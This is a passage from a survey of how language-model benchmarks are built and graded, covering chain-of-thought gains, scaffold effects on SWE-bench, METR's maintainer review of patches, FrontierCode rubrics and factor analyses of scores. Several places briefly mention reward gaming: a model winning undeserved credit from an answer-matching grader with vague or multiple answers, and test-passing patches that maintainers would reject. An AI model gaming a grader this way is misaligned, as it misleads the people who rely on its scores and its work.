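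However, answer matching can't simply replace multiple choice. Filtering removed more than half of the questions and left few in law, history and psychology, so the results apply mostly to science and mathematics. Answer matching also doesn't correct faulty keys, because the grader compares each response with the official answer. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could get undeserved credit by giving a vague answer or several at once. This would matter if someone used the grader as a reward in training, because a model would have thousands of chances to learn such tricks.

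### Allowing or forbidding a chain of thought

Wang and colleagues found that a chain of thought helps much more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied which questions benefit. They ran 14 models on 20 test sets with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for an immediate answer. For MMLU and MMLU-Pro, they then separated the cases with an equals sign in the question or the model's response from those without one.

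These cases accounted for up to 95% of the gain from chain of thought on MMLU and for most of it on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy on the other questions was almost the same with and without a chain of thought. The first group includes, for example, a question where the model counts the numbers from 25 to 100 by writing 100 − 25 + 1 = 76. A question about which authority sets standards for psychologists would normally belong to the second group.

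The wider literature shows the same pattern. Across 110 papers with 1,218 comparisons, a chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. They had models turn word problems into short Python programs, then compared three ways of getting the answer: the model gave it immediately, the model worked through the program step by step, or a computer ran the program. The plan alone produced little of the gain. Working through the steps helped much more, and running the program was usually best. In these models, then, a chain of thought helped mainly by letting the model write out its calculations.

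MMLU-Pro added many worked science problems, which often need calculation. The larger gain on MMLU-Pro is therefore good evidence that it requires more calculation than MMLU, but not that its law or history questions require deeper reasoning.

A model may make a short inference without writing it down, so the lack of a gain on this test doesn't prove that a question needs only recall. And a gain can come from the form of a question. MMLU's moral scenarios, for example, ask about two situations at once, and writing out the two judgements makes it easier to combine them. The equals-sign split is also imperfect, because it depends partly on what the model writes.

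These results come from 2024 models prompted to reason. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, so the 95% figure may no longer hold. The newer models score far higher on GPQA Diamond, but this doesn't show that the figure has changed, because they differ from GPT-4 in much more than their reasoning and GPQA contains plenty of calculation.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a new Google DeepMind benchmark, gives more direct evidence that extra reasoning still helps unevenly, with much larger gains on text and symbolic tasks than on questions about what is in an image. This division differs from the one between calculation and recall, so it remains unclear whether reasoning models now gain much on MMLU's non-mathematical questions.

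### Repeating easy questions

Humanity's First Exam measures how consistently a model can answer questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts.

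The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but passed an average of 85.8% of the families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try and passing 92.4% of the families. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of the families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

Requiring 16 correct answers in a row will lower any score. If Astra's errors were spread at random, it would pass only 0.978^16, or 70%, of the families. It passed far more, so its errors must be concentrated in a few of them. As a rough estimate, it was fully reliable on 92% of the families and wrong about 29% of the time on the other 8%. This is easier to work around than slight unreliability everywhere, if users know which tasks to avoid.

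All five leading models solved every family at least once, so a complete inability to do some of the tasks doesn't explain the drop. But the family score involves both repeating a question and varying it, so a model might fail because its answers vary at random, because a change of wording misleads it, or because one variant is harder than the others.

The selection of questions also lowers the scores, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Leading models had already improved considerably on the test in the six months before its launch, according to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

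Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models. They would presumably score even lower under the 16-answer rule, so 100% is not a fair human standard for the families.

The result is suggestive at most for text exams such as MMLU. Rojas (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the questions include an image, and that errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths make up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%.

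### The same model in different scaffolds

The scaffold determines how much of a file the model receives, which commands it can run and when the attempt ends, so a resolve rate measures the model and the scaffold together.

The scaffold can change which of two models scores higher. On the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, which Yu and colleagues reproduce in *SWE-ABS*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.6% in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold that gives the model only a command line. A scaffold from the company Sonar raised Sonnet's score by 4.4 points to 75.0%, slightly above Gemini's score in mini-SWE-agent.

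*Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) introduces a scaffold, icat-agent, and reports large gains over older scaffolds. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of 53 tasks in software for running AI models, compares mini-SWE-agent with Codex and Claude Code, the scaffolds that OpenAI and Anthropic make for their own models.

| Benchmark | Model | First scaffold | Second scaffold | Change in points | Source |
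|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 3 Pro | mini-SWE-agent, 74.2% | live-SWE-agent, 77.4% | +3.2 | Yu and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5-mini | mini-SWE-agent, 56.2% | icat-agent, 64.6% | +8.4 | *Unlocking Model Potentials* |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-agent, 43.7% | icat-agent, 62.2% | +18.5 | *Unlocking Model Potentials* |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | mini-SWE-agent, 59.1% | icat-agent, 67.4% | +8.3 | *Unlocking Model Potentials* |
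| SWE-Serve | GPT-5.6 Sol | mini-SWE-agent, 75.5% | Codex, 73.6% | −1.9 | *SWE-Serve* |
| SWE-Serve | Claude Opus 5 | mini-SWE-agent, 75.5% | Claude Code, 69.8% | −5.7 | *SWE-Serve* |

The largest gains were reported by the developers of the winning scaffold, who had an incentive to tune it well. Vendors' figures raise the same concern. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points on SWE-bench Verified for Grok 4 when xAI's own scaffold replaced SWE-agent. Six leading models differed by only 4.9 points on SWE-bench Pro when all of them used the same scaffold. On *SWE-Serve*, however, the companies' own scaffolds brought no advantage. Claude Code's deficit of 5.7 points amounts to three of 53 tasks and could easily be chance.

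Dan and colleagues ran a larger and more neutral comparison, testing three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of SWE-bench Pro V2. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. One model, Inkling, was an exception, scoring 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two. The small average effect may not hold on harder benchmarks, because strong models already solve nearly all of V2, leaving little room for a better scaffold to improve results. Token use varied more between scaffolds, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one and 2.6 million in another.

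If a model scores higher in a second scaffold under otherwise equal conditions, the first score understated what it could do. But *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) warns that published results also differ in how long the model may reason and how often it may retry. It cites a vendor figure of 80.0% for GPT-5.2 on Verified, while the leaderboard in *SWE-ABS* lists 71.8% for the same model in mini-SWE-agent. The scaffold or these settings could explain the gap.

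A limit on the number of steps can matter more than the design of the tools. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested a model on writing single functions for Django. The model scored 39.6% in a scaffold that allowed ten steps, 63.5% with 75 steps and 66.6% with no scaffold, so the ten-step score mostly reflected the limit. Technical faults also cause failures. In 13 of Dan and colleagues' runs, the grader crashed because it and the scaffold used different versions of the program that runs JavaScript.

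Scaffolds may also affect the quality of patches in ways that the usual tests miss. Under the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS*, Gemini 3 Pro's gain from live-SWE-agent grows from 3.2 points to 8.6, and Sonnet 4.5's gain from Sonar's scaffold grows from 4.4 to 9.8. Perhaps the more elaborate scaffolds lead a model to check more cases before it submits, but two pairs of leaderboard entries are too few to be sure.

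### Issues rewritten as users would phrase them

SWE-bench gives the model a full bug report, but people who use coding agents often type a line or two. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *RealSWE*. They collected 718 opening requests from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and sorted the contents by type, such as the problem, the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce a bug. In 88% of these requests, the user stated only the problem, sometimes with a minor detail such as a link. Only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and Pro gave so little information.

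A language model then rewrote 381 of the benchmark tasks in the style of the real requests, removing the kinds of information that users usually leave out. The code, the gold patch and the tests stayed the same. The resolve rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 points, with a drop of about nine points on bug fixes and less than four on new features. The ranking changed a little. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, but the models it overtook had been at most a point ahead.

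Kim and colleagues could also see what caused the drop, because they could add or remove each kind of information separately. Stating the desired behaviour raised the resolve rate on bug fixes by eight points, nearly as much as the whole drop. For new features, explaining why the user wanted them raised the rate by up to seven points. Steps to reproduce a bug and details of the user's system made no measurable difference. Casual wording had only small effects, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that rewording an issue without removing information lowered scores by two points at most.

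The drop shows that models depend on information that real users often omit. It is less clear that they misunderstand short requests, because the hidden tests still check for what the original issue asked. A shortened issue can lose a detail that the tests require, such as the name of a new function. Some of the 6.4 points may therefore come from tasks that the rewriting made unfair. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), a method for generating training tasks, makes sure that each description names any new function the tests require.

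The drop is probably larger than the loss that users experience, for two reasons. Kim and colleagues could use only issues that originally contained every kind of information, so there was more to remove from them than from other issues. They also kept only the first message of each real session, whereas a user who gets the wrong fix can explain what they wanted.

Bug reports often include the user's own guess about the cause, such as a suspicion that a variable is empty at a certain line. *XYEval* (2026) replaces this guess with a misleading one and leaves the description of the bug unchanged. If the misleading guess were added alongside the original, a drop in score could come from the conflict between them. Replacing the original avoids this, but it also removes a hint that may have been useful. A drop therefore shows that the misleading guess did harm only if the score is also lower than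 on the same issue with no guess.

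## Human review of code that passed the tests

A project's maintainers might reject a patch that passes every test. They have to read and extend the code for years, so they also care about things SWE-bench's tests don't check, such as whether the patch follows the project's conventions, repeats existing code or changes more than it needs to.

### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed models' patches for SWE-bench Verified. Two were from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one from pytest (which runs tests). Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and models score about as well on these as on the whole set.

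The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR uploaded each patch to a private GitHub copy of the old repository, where a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, as in normal work. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch, although the style may sometimes have revealed this. Nobody had asked the models to write tests, so METR told the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which made the review a little easier to pass than a real one.

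Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also measured how often they reject code that is good enough. It mixed in 47 human-written gold patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rejections seem to have been about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated the average gold patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable.

METR treats this 68% as the baseline and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. In its example, a model whose patches the maintainers accept on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%. Test scores need no correction, because every gold patch passes the tests.

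After the adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Before adjustment, the maintainers therefore accepted around 40% of the patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches. METR says that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the passing patches, which is between the refusal rates of about 42% with the adjustment and 61% without it.

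The baseline is the least certain part of this calculation. With only 47 gold patches, the true acceptance rate for human code could be from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be roughly 16 points at 55% and 30 points at 81%, so it doesn't disappear. The maintainers may also have recognised some gold patches, since that code became part of their projects. If they did, the baseline is too high and the models' adjusted scores are too low.

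The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn and 23 for Sphinx to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so it's impossible to tell whether the models write worse code for pytest or its reviewer was stricter.

METR repeated the comparison with a lower bar, requiring only that the maintainer judge a patch more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the gold patches met this bar, but the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores, so fussiness about details doesn't explain the gap.

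Maintainers who refused a patch gave their main reason. Some patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, and these are the kind of false positives that other researchers found by writing extra tests. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had functional faults. Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only problem was quality, and Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

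METR also found that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted maintainer scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR included only the models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the adjusted maintainer scores rose faster.

METR's adjusted and unadjusted trends together imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted maintainer scores by about 18. Even if this difference is real, it doesn't mean passing patches are getting worse. If maintainers had accepted a constant share of the passing patches, the maintainer scores would have risen by only about 16 points a year, so the share they accept seems to have held steady or grown slightly.

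Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not claim that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The study covers only one benchmark and one scaffold, and its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Models have improved so much since then that the 24-point gap may no longer hold.

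The result still matters for anyone who uses these tests to label training data. Most of the patches from these five models that were labeled "right" were ones a maintainer would have sent back. A reward model trained on such labels learns to predict whether code passes the tests, which is a lower standard than being code a project would want.

### Over-strict tests and rejected patches

In its main analysis, METR assumes that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. Maintainers would have accepted a failed patch for only one of those issues. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, in which OpenAI judged 59% of 138 hard tasks to be flawed, mostly because their tests could reject correct solutions.

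OpenAI's reviewers counted tests that could reject a valid patch, while METR counted valid patches that the tests had rejected. The pylint test that imports `get_annotation` by name is too strict regardless of what models submit, but it produces a false negative only when a model writes a correct fix and gives the function another name. A patch that uses another name and also draws the diagrams wrongly should fail.

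METR also holds patches to a higher standard in its count. Suppose a patch fixes the bug but fails an over-strict test, and is so clumsy that the maintainer would refuse it anyway. METR would not count this as a test error, although OpenAI's reviewers might well call the test unfair. The maintainers refused about 60% of the patches that passed, so there could be quite a few such cases among those that failed.

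The samples also differ. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model often failed, where bad tests are likely to be concentrated. METR did not choose its 31 patches at random; they came from a pilot and a later check. One case in 27 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. METR's finding is therefore good evidence that over-strict tests don't explain the gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions, but weak evidence that the tests are fair.

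### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a grader

METR's method is too slow for routine testing because a maintainer must read every new patch. In FrontierCode, maintainers write down their standards once so that a program can apply them to any patch. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, launched the benchmark in June 2026, and Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Introducing FrontierCode*. More than 20 developers built 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories that they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, but they come with the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style.

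One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The model has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and sends it to the standard error stream, then use that function for every warning in the code. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called the new function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error stream. The output is the same as if the whole message had gone through the function, so the patch would pass a test of the output. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there. The patch fails the maintainer's criteria, which require the whole message to go through the function.

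Each task has a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. Some are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, such as correct behaviour or acceptable speed. Others, such as readability, are non-blocking. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets. If the blockers carry 60% of the weight and a patch meets all of them plus half of the rest by weight, it scores 80%.

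In practice, the score depends mostly on the blockers. Cognition (2026) reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53.8% on the full set of tasks and passed every blocker on 57.6% of them. Its passing patches therefore averaged about 93%, so the non-blocking criteria lowered its overall score by only about four points.

The grader runs ordinary tests for correct behaviour and checks that the project's own build and formatting commands run without errors. It also uses a language model to review the code for qualities such as readability.

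FrontierCode usually requires the model to write its own tests, which must fail when the grader runs them on the old code. SWE-bench chooses its fail-to-pass tests by the same logic. But a test can easily satisfy FrontierCode's check by accident. If it calls a function introduced by the patch, it will fail on the old code whatever it checks, because the function doesn't exist there.

Scope checks limit which files a patch may change and how many lines it may add. When file-level limits are too coarse, a language model can check that the changes stay within a smaller unit, such as a single function.

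Lu and colleagues also try to prevent the false negatives that over-strict tests cause. Before the tests run, a program called mutagent uses a language model to adapt them, or sometimes the application code, to the submitted solution. In the pylint task, it could replace `get_annotation` with the name used in the solution. This allows many more valid solutions to pass, but the language model could also weaken a test by mistake.

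Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete patch, then writes an unusual but valid one to see whether the rubric rejects it. The author must also write four solutions of different quality whose scores spread across the scale. A Cognition researcher reviews every task by hand.

Lu and colleagues say that this process reduced errors by 81%, but they describe that figure in one place as the drop in the false positive rate compared with SWE-bench Pro, and in another as the drop in all grading errors compared with other leading benchmarks. A grader could improve a lot on one of these measures without improving as much on the other.

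Rubrics can also grade work that has no tests. The first part of *SWE Atlas* has 124 questions about how large programs behave. One asks what sequence of connection attempts a mail server makes when the receiving server doesn't respond, and which log entries mark each retry. To answer, an agent has to run the software and trace what happens. The top models passed 30% of the questions when an answer had to satisfy its whole rubric. As with the families in Humanity's First Exam, a rule that allows no misses can give good work a low score.

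### FrontierCode scores from June to October

Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every level of reasoning effort and reported the results for its best level. They divided the tasks into three nested sets. Extended has all 150 tasks, Main has the 100 hardest, and Diamond has the 50 hardest. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on all three, with 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Kimi K2.6, the best open model, scored 37% on Extended, 16% on Main and 3.8% on Diamond.

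The low Diamond scores, which got most of the attention, partly reflect how Cognition divided the tasks. Because the sets are nested, scores on the easier tasks can be calculated by subtraction. On the 50 easiest tasks, a third of the benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored about 87% and Kimi K2.6 about 79%. On the middle 50, they scored about 55% and 28%.

Cognition warned at the end of June that upcoming adjustments might change the rankings slightly. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the revised version, which kept the Main and Extended sets. This version allows models to use the internet but gives a score of zero to any run in which the model consulted a source containing the solution.

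Version 2.0 followed in October and changed much more. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the tasks come from 55% more repositories and now include security fixes and performance improvements. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines. Tasks also have 43% more blockers. Many of these test thoroughness by checking requirements that the prompt doesn't state but a careful programmer should infer. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and a sibling part has the same bug, the model should fix both.

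Cognition published both scores for eight models:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
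| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

The versions are effectively different exams, so a change in score from one to the other doesn't show whether models have improved. The extra blockers alone could lower scores considerably, even if the code were just as good. If a patch has an independent 90% chance of meeting each blocker, it has a 48% chance of passing a task with seven blockers and a 35% chance of passing one with ten. The difference between Opus 4.8's 13.4% in June and Opus 5.5's 45.5% in October doesn't measure progress either, because Diamond contained only the hardest third of the original tasks.

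Comparing models within a version makes more sense. The eight models' scores were within 11 points on version 1.1 and are spread over 28 points on 2.0. Cognition sees the wider spread as a sign that the new version distinguishes better between levels of ability. It probably does, though the spread would also grow if the new criteria suited some models' coding style.

### Objections to grading by rubric

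METR's baseline shows that maintainers disagree with each other and with their own past decisions. Reviewers also disagree about more than style, including whether a benchmark task is broken. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the AI agents and the human engineers reached the same verdict on 74% of the flagged tasks, according to The Decoder. The agents called 70% of these tasks broken and the engineers 87%, so they would have agreed on about 65% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.26.

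A fixed rubric removes some of this noise because it applies the same criteria to every model. But the criteria reflect one maintainer's view, and another maintainer of the same project might have chosen different blockers. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) finds the approach closer to human code review than pass rates are, but objects that it introduces subjectivity. The `LOG_WARNING()` criterion is well founded, but whether violating it deserves a zero is a matter of taste, since a real reviewer could ask for the change in one sentence and merge the patch minutes later.

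The thoroughness criteria raise a similar problem. OpenAI faulted SWE-bench Verified for tests that checked for behaviour the issue didn't mention. FrontierCode includes such checks on purpose, on the grounds that the model should have inferred the requirement from the code. That is fair when the same bug appears in two neighbouring functions, but not when the requirement is an arbitrary choice that only the maintainer could know about.

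Outsiders can't check the tasks, because Cognition keeps them private to prevent contamination. Cognition's own audits suggest that such material needs a lot of checking, since they often found overlooked cases in code that projects had merged. One audit found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

These audits also make the scores harder to interpret. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the one the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. The rubrics may therefore be stricter than the standard maintainers applied to human contributors. Lu and colleagues report no human baseline like METR's 68%, so a score of 45% could be far below the human standard or fairly close to it. Grading a sample of merged human patches with the same rubrics would help settle this. A blind review by other maintainers would also help, because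 it could test Lu and colleagues' claim that a project would approve any patch that meets its rubric.

Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells a coding agent and trains its own coding model, SWE-2. Epoch AI publishes scores for version 1.1, but it takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so they are not an independent check. The models ran in different scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and Cognition's Devin, which makes small differences between their scores hard to interpret.

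The scores show no obvious favouritism. SWE-2 came third of eight on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0, and Cognition published both results. The benchmark's criteria could still be biased in a subtler way. Cognition argues that a good agent should take an informal request, work out what the user left unsaid and finish the job without repeated corrections. Cognition is trying to sell an agent that works this way, and a developer who prefers to give exact instructions and review each step might weigh the criteria differently.

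## What scores across many models have in common

Inspecting a benchmark's tasks, tests and passing answers reveals its faults but doesn't establish which ability its score reflects. To investigate that, researchers can compare the scores of many models across many benchmarks. If two benchmarks rank the models in nearly the same order, they may be measuring the same thing, even if one is called a reasoning test and the other a knowledge test.

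### Factor analysis on a small table

Suppose five invented models take two sets of exam questions and two coding tests.

| Model | History questions | Chemistry questions | Bug fixes | New features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 29% | 26% | 7% |
| B | 57% | 54% | 21% | 8% |
| C | 58% | 57% | 38% | 27% |
| D | 61% | 58% | 57% | 44% |
| E | 86% | 77% | 58% | 39% |

Scores on the two sets of questions have a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the scores rise and fall exactly in step and 0 means they are unrelated. Scores on the two coding tests also correlate at 0.98. Scores on either set of questions correlate less with scores on either coding test, at 0.70 to 0.73.

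Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce such a pattern. Psychologists developed it for human test-takers, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes how it applies to models, with benchmark tasks as the test items and models as the test-takers.

Model B scores 10 points below the five-model average overall, but the gap is 1 to 3 points on the question tests and 17 to 19 points on the coding tests. Model D leans the other way, towards code. Two numbers per model, an overall level and a lean towards questions or code, therefore reproduce the table almost exactly.

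Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. In this table, that sum is the simple average, which accounts for 85% of the variation. The difference between question scores and code scores accounts for another 14%. One factor therefore dominates here, but coding is partly separate from knowledge. The calculation doesn't show what the main factor is. Model E could have more general ability than model A, or it could just be larger and newer.

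### How strong the common factor is

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 when people take different cognitive tests, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. They had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general factor but found only one, which combined reading with subject knowledge. The set of tests was narrow, since nine of the 12 came from MMLU and none involved coding.

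*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used a broader set of eight benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, which has 164 short Python problems. Across 77 models, the main component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the top three for about 97%. The third component mostly reflected programming. The sample included models trained specifically on code, which probably made a programming component easier to detect.

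Newer studies still find a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor behind ten widely used benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, finds one in a much smaller sample, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one in a more varied set of tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds one in a set of reasoning tasks but argues that it is largely a proxy for model size.

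| Source | Models and tests | Share of variation captured by the main factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 8 benchmarks | Nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least eight scores, benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |
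| Kearns | Models on a public leaderboard, 19 reasoning tasks | 72% of the variation that the tasks share |

These percentages aren't directly comparable because they depend heavily on which models were tested. If the models range from very weak to very strong, scores on almost any two benchmarks will be highly correlated, since the strong models outscore the weak ones on both.

Krakauer also suggests that the factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. It accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. The later group has only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change.

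### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one factor explains most of the variation in scores, a single number can summarise a model's results on many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into such a number, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It can compare models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark as 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and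 25% on ARC-AGI. At a capability of 150, it should score 59% and 72%.

Epoch AI estimates all three quantities at once from the published scores. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how capable a model is. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

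The formula doesn't account for a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Applied to the invented table, it would give model B one middling number, which would predict too low a score on history and too high a score on bug fixes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who present the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do, but they chose it for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, they found that the index explained an average of 81% of the variation.

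The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a measure based on how long people take to do the tasks a model can complete. SWE-bench Verified scores alone predicted that logarithm less accurately than guessing its average would. This is a good argument for merging benchmarks, although the index and the time horizon both rise with almost any improvement in models, so they would correlate even if they measured different abilities.

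Combining benchmarks into one index averages out some of the faults specific to each, but not the faults they share. Epoch AI warns that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which would inflate its index too. Developers may also publish only their best results, which Epoch AI tries to offset by running benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards.

### Do coding scores separate from knowledge scores?

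Benchmark scores cluster by subject, but only partly. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of models instead of their exact scores, between benchmarks grouped as mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same group and 0.68 for two in different groups. If the groups measured separate abilities, the median across groups should be much lower.

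The lowest published correlation between a coding test and a knowledge test, Krakauer's 0.04 for HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, is weak evidence for his suggestion that the two are nearly independent. His method accepts any pair of tests that at least five models have taken, and with only five, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.87 to 0.89. HumanEval also correlates strongly with the original MMLU in his data, even after he removes the effect of release date.

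Krakauer's other evidence for separate abilities has a similar problem. After he removed the main factor from five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he reads as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But the main factor is close to a simple average of the five tests, so removing it means that a model above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

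The evidence that developers' models differ in their strengths is more convincing. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its index predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores also found a small second component, associated with being relatively good at tasks where a model operates a computer and relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. This component, named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, was only borderline significant.

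Epoch AI has since calculated separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, these keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimate a model's capability from its scores in one field. Its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude models have been better at software engineering than their general index suggests. Their shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics indices of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within a point of their general index. The separate indices can't show whether coding is improving faster than mathematics, because the method scales both to rise at the same overall pace.

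Even a clear separation between coding and knowledge scores might come from the test format. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure and checked whether those in the same group agreed more with each other than with the rest.

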